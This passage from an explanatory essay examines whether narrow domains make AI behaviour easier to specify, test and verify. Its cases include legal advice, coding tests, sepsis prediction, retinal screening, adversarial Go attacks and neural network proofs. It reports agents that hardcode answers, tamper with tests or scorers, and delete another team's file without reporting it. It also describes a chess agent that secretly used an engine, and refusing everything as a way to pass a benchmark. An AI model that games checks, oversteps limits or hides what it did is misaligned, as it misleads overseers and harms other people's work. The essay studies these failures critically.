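Then the owner writes back, "If the March emails went in April, is that early enough?" The owner's system may have deleted the emails in April, in which case the owner needs a defence that a lawyer may properly provide. Or the owner may be planning to delete them tonight and lie about the date. A human lawyer would ask questions, check the server logs and form a view of the client, because the rule depends on what the lawyer knows. The assistant has only this ambiguous sentence, so it could abandon an honest client by refusing or help a dishonest one by answering fully.

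Even if the assistant correctly concludes that the owner is planning a fraud, it still needs a rule for what to do next. The duty of confidentiality generally prevents a lawyer from warning the former employee, though the exceptions vary by state. In a law firm, the assistant could alert the supervising lawyer, but an assistant sold directly to small businesses may have no supervising lawyer to alert.

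TRIDENT's labels are reliable partly because its reviewers removed cases like this one, discarding every request they disagreed about. The correct response to every remaining request is to refuse. The benchmark can detect a model that helps with obvious misconduct, as specialised models often do, but a model that refused everything would also pass.

A specification that also requires the model to be useful rules this out. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, write such a specification as two conditions on a model's response $y$ to a request $x$:

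$$\Pr[\,y \in S_C(x)\,] \ge 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for harmful } x$$

$$\Pr[\,y \in H_C(x)\,] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for benign } x$$

Here $C$ is a written policy, such as a professional code. $S_C(x)$ is the set of responses that comply with it, and $H_C(x)$ is the smaller set that also help the user. The developer will tolerate small failure rates $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the model may break the policy in at most one in a hundred responses to a harmful request. A model that always refuses meets the condition for harmful requests but fails the one for benign requests.

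The conditions are exact, but the profession supplies only $C$. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the two sets directly and that listing acceptable responses by hand takes a lot of work. Also, neither condition applies to the question about the March emails until someone decides whether it is harmful or benign, which is unclear.

### Coding

Programming looks like the best case for the argument that correct behaviour is easier to specify in a narrow domain, because a computer can check a program against much of its specification. A test gives the program an input and compares its output with the right one, and a developer can run thousands of tests in minutes. For some programs, developers can also obtain a machine-checked proof that covers every input. Tests, however, cover only the inputs somebody chose. If a developer asks for a program that recognises leap years and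 supplies tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, a program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass them all, but it will wrongly count 1900 as a leap year.

| What the program does | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 (no test) | 2028 (no test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full calendar rule | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers yes if 4 divides the year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, wrongly | Yes |
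| Answers yes only for 2024 and 2000 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, wrongly |

All three programs pass. The divide-by-4 program contains an honest mistake about century years. The program that contains only the two expected answers is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. An extra test for 1900 would catch the divide-by-4 program but not the reward-hacking one, which happens to give the right answer for that year.

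In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents (models that can run programs and edit files by themselves) problems where they could easily write the expected answers directly into their code or edit the test files. Keeping some tests hidden from the agents improved detection of this cheating only slightly, while a language model that judged the agents' work was very good at recognising unambiguous cases. The better check therefore relied on judging what the developer had meant, which the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

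Agents can also pass tests by taking shortcuts. Those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include skipping verification steps, working out answers from nearby metadata and tampering with the scoring functions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test problem using information it would not have in a realistic setting. The resulting code may be correct, in which case no test of the code could detect the problem.

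This behaviour is not rare. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% of the agents cheated.

The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The security company Gray Swan launched it in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and some details of the method.

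| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are averages over all 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan describes as "ordinary tasks", so they don't measure cheating at programming. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, but one scenario that Faisal describes is closer to system maintenance than to writing code. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up building software. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

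The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%, according to Faisal, so the order of the best few models means little. But the models all faced the same scenarios, so a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% must come mostly from differences between the models, including how their developers trained them. The models in the table are all general, so the figures can't show whether a specialised coding model would cheat less, but they make it hard to believe that exact checks are enough to prevent cheating.

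### Side constraints

The agent in the build cache freed up space, but it failed to respect other people's work, a constraint any colleague would take for granted. Limiting the agent to software maintenance would not have given it that constraint.

The same gap can appear in chess, which has about as exact a goal as any domain. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a game against a strong chess program would test "your ability to play chess", with a chess engine available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 of them and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five further attempts. The second sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent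 cheating comes from a vague specification. Even a complete specification of chess would not have included the missing definition, because it has nothing to do with how chess works.

Even clear rules don't always prevent cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, Britain's AI Security Institute counted actions as cheating if they went outside the permitted scope or if the rules explicitly prohibited them. Models cheated even though nobody had prompted them to, and the institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Developers also can't list every cheat in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable loopholes in a standard set of terminal and coding tasks, partly to test whether a warning in the prompt also prevents cheats that the warning doesn't cover.

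Users' complaints also suggest that side constraints cause much of the trouble. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, many of them from sites for programmers. It classes 43.4% as overeagerness, where an agent did more than the user wanted, and 17.2% as destructive actions, against 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. One report can fall into several categories, a language model assigned the labels, and nobody has verified the incidents. People also notice a missing folder more easily than a rigged test, so the figures probably understate cheating.

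Narrowness makes some side constraints easier to specify. A hospital can hold its assistant to the privacy rules that already bind its staff. A billing chatbot can follow a simple rule that wouldn't work for a general assistant, which is to hand over every question that isn't about a bill. Deciding which questions to hand over within a domain is harder. A medical assistant should send a feverish baby to a doctor but not everyone with a cold, and deciding who needs a doctor takes medical judgement. The requirements of honesty hardly change between domains. An assistant should not invent a source, whether a clinical trial or a court judgment, or claim to have run a test that it skipped.

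### From the specification to the training signal

Developers have to train a model on something they can compute, which rarely captures the whole specification. A coding model rewarded for passing tests would get the full reward for the leap-year program with two answers written into it. A medical model rewarded with points like HealthBench's would get more than half of them for the reply that left out the doctor. Automatic checks make a domain attractive for training but also give the model something to exploit. NIST warns evaluators that their scoring functions "must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming", and the same applies to rewards.

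Wu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training on the written policy itself. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that violate it. The model in training answers them without seeing the policy, while a reference copy has the policy in its prompt. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's until the model behaves as if the policy were in its own prompt. The method concentrates on requests where the policy changes the response most, because the model would learn little from the others.

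In Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, this reduced the average failure rate on four safety tests from 31.5% to 7.0%, while putting the policy in the prompt reduced it only to 19.3%. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on a test of these fell from 94.4 to 88.8. The paper reports that the method also works for medical, legal and financial policies, but these figures come from general safety tests, so a developer doesn't need a narrow domain to benefit. The training signal depends on how the copy interprets the policy, so if the copy misinterprets the rule about destroying evidence, the model will learn the same mistake.

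Whether developers can measure a failure may matter more than which domain it occurs in. To reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a developer can collect questions with known answers, have a simulated user insist on a wrong one, and count how often the model gives in. Training can then aim to lower that count. The same method works for questions about drug doses, filing deadlines and capital cities. The model might learn to resist only in conversations that look like the test, but the developer can at least see whether the count falls.

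A reply to the owner's question about the March emails is much harder to score, even if the model does only legal work. Lawyers would have to grade it, and where they disagree, the reward depends on which lawyer graded it. The developer could drop every case on which the experts disagreed, as TRIDENT did. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but the model would get no training on the requests where a lawyer's judgement matters most.

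## How far testing can cover a narrow domain

Once developers have decided what counts as a right answer, they have to find out how often their model gives one. A narrow domain should make this easier, because there are fewer kinds of input to try. How much easier depends on what developers can conclude from passed tests.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in use. If each test is an independent draw from those inputs, the chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

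$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Passing 300 tests without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a developer who expects one would have to plan for about 47,000 tests to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, an assistant answering 2,000 questions a day would fail about once every five days.

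The bound depends on three assumptions that testers often break. First, the tests have to come from real use. Exam questions don't qualify, because patients leave out details that an exam includes. Second, the tests have to be independent. If a team writes 300 questions and rewords each one a hundred times, it has 30,000 tests, but the true bound may be closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000, since a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Third, the model in use has to be the one that the team tested.

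Even when all this holds, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across all users. If one question in 500 concerns a newborn, 30,000 tests include only about 60 such questions. Passing all 60 rules out only failure rates above about 5% on questions about newborns, which is not enough assurance for a children's ward.

The formula does not include the size of the domain, so a billing chatbot and a general chatbot both need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the same claim about their average failure rate. The maker of the billing chatbot can more easily collect and grade a fair sample. One group of experts can mark all the answers, and next year's questions will probably resemble last year's, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general chatbot.

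### Testing every input

In some narrow domains developers can skip sampling and test everything. Take a program that warns about drug interactions in a hospital that uses 2,000 drugs. A nurse picks two names from a menu, and the program reports whether a patient can take them together. The number of possible pairs is

$$\binom{2000}{2} = \frac{2000 \times 1999}{2} = 1{,}999{,}000$$

A computer that runs a thousand checks a second would finish in 33 minutes. Somebody also has to work out the right answers, which takes much longer. The table assumes that a pharmacist needs one minute per answer and works 2,000 hours a year.

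| What the nurse can enter | Possible inputs | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | 1,999,000 | 17 years |
| Two drugs, each at one of three doses | 17,991,000 | 150 years |
| Three drugs | 1,331,334,000 | 11,000 years |
| Any question in words | No practical limit | No practical limit |

Seventeen pharmacists could review every pair in a year. After that there would be no failure rate to estimate, and it wouldn't matter how often each pair comes up in practice. The review would be only as good as the pharmacists' knowledge, and some interactions have not been discovered. Complete testing is also easiest where a model is least needed afterwards. A hospital with 1,999,000 reviewed answers could store them in a table and stop using the model, though the model might have saved a lot of work by drafting the table.

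Checking pairs is not enough, because many patients take more than two drugs. For example, an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure, a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller are particularly dangerous to the kidneys when a patient takes all three. A computer could run through the 1.33 billion triples, but no hospital could check the answers. Doses make the problem worse, because they vary continuously and depend on the patient's weight and kidney function.

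If the hospital replaces the menu with a text box, a patient can ask, "Is it OK to have my water tablets with what the dentist gave me?" The subject is still drug interactions, but developers can't list every way of asking about them. The form of the input therefore matters as much as the subject, and may matter more than the choice of model. Developers could put a general model behind the two-drug menu, set it to always give the same answer for the same pair, and test it on every pair as thoroughly as they could test a specialised model.

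### Screening for eye disease

The best evidence that narrowness helps testing comes from IDx-DR, a system that takes photographs rather than text as input. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Like a chess engine, it is narrow in capability. It uses two photographs of each eye and gives one of three results: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or photographs too poor to judge.

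*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI system after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, along with scans of the central retina. Expert readers graded these without seeing the system's results.

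Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. The trial reported that its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 87.2%, with a plausible range of 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly cleared, was 90.7% after a correction for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. The trial's plan required it to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities between 33% and 73% against the same grading standard.

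The trial's design made the assumptions behind such figures more likely to hold. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The patients and staff also resembled those who would later use the system. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to poorer photographs and partly to the stricter grading standard, which could reveal disease that the system's own pictures didn't show.

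The trial is much less informative about the rarest and most serious cases. The system identified all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease. By the $3/n$ rule, it could still miss up to 19% of such patients, or 17% by the exact formula, though its good results on other severe cases make a miss rate that high unlikely.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system for a stated intended use, the regulator's term for a device's purpose and patient group. Clinics may use it to detect more than mild retinopathy in people aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These conditions are close to those of the trial, so the statistical assumption that the tests resemble real use becomes a condition of sale.

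The same limit excludes other eye diseases. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system referred only five of them. Not referring the other six was consistent with its specification, but a patient who hears that the system found nothing may believe that both eyes are healthy.

Later reports are encouraging, but they mostly measure uptake rather than accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics and notes that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100% in a randomised trial.

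Other retinal systems provide stronger evidence that the approach works beyond one product. EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral across 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported three more pivotal studies of another system, with over 1,200 patients in total.

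### Predicting sepsis

A narrow task does not guarantee a good test. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. It is far simpler than any language model and as narrow as the retinal system.

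Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

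Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at that university published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. They had tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3. A test that compares scores with the formal criteria would count this as a warning 45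 minutes ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and the antibiotic order helped raise the score.

This kind of error is called label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays by changing which scores counted.

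| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the drop happened because less is known about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But Epic's model fell further, and Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotic input was one reason.

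An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the case to argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, and describes the antibiotic input as unavailable in deployment. Kamran and colleagues' results suggest that it was available but came too late to be useful. The model also wasn't complex. People could have inspected every weight and still missed the problem, which was in the timing of the test.

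Epic replied that hospitals could set a higher alert threshold to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it can't improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Better evidence for the model comes from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Its physicians found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when staff could see the alerts. An alert that gives a doctor little information may still lead someone to act faster, which is a reason to test a system's effect on patients as well as its accuracy.

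Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the doctors' first orders, so the new version can give early warning.

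False alarms remain a problem. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The new version also needs a blood count to produce a reliable score in the first hour, and the study had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for lack of one. The results may also somewhat overstate the new version's accuracy, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Overall sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

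Results also depend on how predictions are counted. Wong and colleagues' highest figures come from evaluating each patient's record as a whole. When each score counts as a separate prediction for the rest of the stay, the AUROC falls to between 0.72 and 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the many studies that report only whole-record results. Results for individual scores would matter more to a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

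By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of Epic's sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The FDA first cleared a continuous AI sepsis monitor in 2026, and it was a rival company's, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. Epic's model thus spread without the kind of trial that the retinal system had to pass before its first sale, although the two tasks are about equally narrow.

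### Opponents who look for failures

Tests drawn from ordinary use are weak evidence of how a model handles inputs chosen to make it fail. The board game Go ought to be the easiest place to guard against such inputs, because its rules are exact, each turn allows only a few hundred moves, and programs play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, could probably play thousands of games against professionals without losing.

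Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

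The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by exploiting one flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups and loses the whole ring. Human experts have learned to use the trick without a computer, and it also works against several other Go programs.

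In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist them. They also trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old type. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

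| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

In all these games the defender examined 65,536 positions per move, and the defences did worse with less search. At 512 positions, still a superhuman setting for KataGo, one attacker beat a version trained on attack positions in 91% of games, using a new trick unrelated to rings. The attacker needed only 6% of the computation that had gone into the defender.

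The defences stopped almost all the attacks they had trained on and made new ones harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But a defender that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed against a slightly different one, even though a person who understands the trick sees the variants as the same. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mostly from games against itself and so seldom meets strange opponents. If so, a program trained differently might do better, and they suggest exposing it to a much larger variety of attacks.

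These results limit what a narrow domain can guarantee when people have a reason to cause failures. Someone trying to get opioids from a dosing assistant, or a fraudulent claim past an insurer's model, will choose requests to make the model fail rather than send a random sample of ordinary ones. The Go attackers could query the defender as often as they liked, which is unusual, but anyone who can run a copy of a medical model can do the same. The problem is much smaller for the retinal system, because patients have nothing to gain from a wrong result.

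### When the model or its surroundings change

Developers who find a failure usually fix it and run the tests again. If the second run finds no failures, the $3/n$ bound still doesn't apply, because they changed the model in order to pass those particular tests. After its extra training, for example, KataGo beat the old attack but lost to new ones. The developers need a fresh sample, in principle after every update, since even harmless-looking fine-tuning can shift a model's safety scores. Collecting and testing one might take an afternoon for a coding model with automatic tests, but the first retinal trial took seven months to enrol its patients.

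Test results can also become outdated even when the model stays the same. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT of a sepsis algorithm that became much less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic because hospitals were treating different patients. Similarly, results from one hospital may not apply at another. To catch 60% of cases with Epic's new version, one health system in Wong and colleagues' study had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. Each of the four health systems had also tuned the model on its own records, so the study in effect tested four different models.

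Regulators treat some changes as needing new evidence. The makers of the retinal system later paired it with a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Because the input had changed, they ran a new trial, even though the disease and the kind of patient were the same. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial, which took place at eight primary care sites in 2023, again with advice from the FDA on its design.

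The FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, listing the intended changes, the tests each one must pass before release, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. For example, a plan could cover retraining the retinal system on more photographs, but extending it to glaucoma would need a new review. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. They do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance.

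Such plans suit a manufacturer that controls its own model and has a fixed measure of success. A company that sells a medical assistant built on another firm's general model may not control when the model is updated or what changes. It can pay for access to a fixed version, but when the supplier retires that version, the company has to test the replacement as a new model, even if its own instructions, filters and database have not changed.

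## What can be formally proved about a narrow model and its outputs

Tests support claims only about inputs like those tested, so a Go program with a nearly perfect record could still lose to an attacker. A formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, including the ones an attacker would choose.

Some proofs are about a network, for example that a collision-avoidance system never outputs a command that keeps a drone flying towards an aircraft close ahead. Others are about a single output, for example that an AI-written program sorts every list correctly. Proofs about a network are far easier when the network is small and narrow, but proofs about an output work equally well whichever model produced it.

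### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard example of a proof about a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice in all the situations between those tested.

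Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden neurons and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The advice is either "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten desired properties of these networks as bounds on the numbers. One covers an aircraft directly ahead and flying towards the drone:

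$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, $\theta$ is its direction and $\psi$ is its heading. Both angles are in radians relative to the drone's course, and the speeds are in feet per second. For every combination of values within these bounds, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score.

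### A proof with two neurons

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is therefore either on or off, and once a solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the remaining problem is linear and standard methods can solve it quickly.

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output $y$, similar to the one Katz and colleagues use as an illustration:

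$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. A solver might first calculate that both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both be large at once. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases.

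| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | $-x$ | 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, which proves the property for every $x$ in the range. If the property had been that $y$ never exceeds 0.8, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as $x = 0.9$.

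Two neurons give four cases, and $n$ neurons give up to $2^n$. For 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many to check. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice a solver can skip most of the splits. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum is positive throughout the range is always on, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

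Their solver proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they checked, in about eight hours of computing. It took about 110 hours to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that covered almost the whole input range of a single network. On another network, it found an input where the network's advice contradicted the original table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining.

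One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers had not allowed for when they wrote the property. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the property. Experts did not specify exactly what they wanted at the first attempt, even for networks with only five inputs and five possible answers.

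The proofs also cover only the advice. Proving that aircraft following it never collide would require a model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

### What solvers can handle now

Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The best solver settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a limit of about two minutes each.

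| Network | Weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter for chatbots | 4,000 | One label for every point in a box around known rewordings |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice within ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Right label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Right label when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

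The last row makes solvers look more powerful than they are. The competition included only 18 problems on VGG16, and some changed only a single pixel. A solver can verify a large network if the range of inputs is tiny, because most neurons then stay either on or off across the whole range. The image properties also cover only small changes to one known picture, so proving them doesn't show that the network will classify a new picture correctly.

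Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers were deliberately designed to be shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Commercial language models are much larger, with billions of weights.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps only up to a point. One such image classifier in the competition labelled 85% of test images correctly, but for only 60% could the best solver prove that small changes to the image would leave the label correct. The solver timed out on another 14% after 1,000 seconds each.

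Solvers can also be wrong. The fourth-placed solver gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so a proof can fail for an input on the boundary. Ladner and colleagues want future solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### The missing statement about medical advice

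The competition comes closest to medicine with the text filter, which sorts messages into two classes before they reach a chatbot. A language model first turns each message into 30 numbers, which define a point. The researchers reword a known medical message in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains the points for those versions, and check whether a tiny network gives every point in the box the right label. A solver can prove this in seconds. But a patient's own wording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

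A proof about the reply would need the same form as the ACAS Xu proofs, which show that every input in one set produces an output in another. The main obstacle is that nobody can define those sets for patients' messages and the model's replies. "Within 1,800 feet" is a bound on one ACAS Xu input, but no such bound picks out every message from a patient with failing kidneys, since many of these patients won't mention their kidneys. The number of possible messages is less of a problem, because the ACAS Xu ranges already contain infinitely many points.

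The set of safe replies is just as hard to define, because the same sentence about ibuprofen may help one patient and injure another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes in the world. Whether advice is harmful depends on its outcome, so a proof of safety would also need a model of how the advice affects the patient. Neither a faster solver nor training the model only on medicine would help with this.

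Changing the interface would help more. Suppose a hospital replaces the conversation with a form for age, weight, kidney function and drug, from which a small network calculates the dose. The network could not answer a patient's questions, but its developers could try to prove that the dose never exceeds a limit, or that it never rises as kidney function falls. The competition already includes properties of the second kind, for example for networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last.

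### Checking the output instead

If nobody can prove enough about a model, users can still require a proof with each of its outputs. This works best for programs and mathematics. For a program, the user supplies a formal statement of what it should do, the model writes the program and a proof that the program meets that statement, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the proof.

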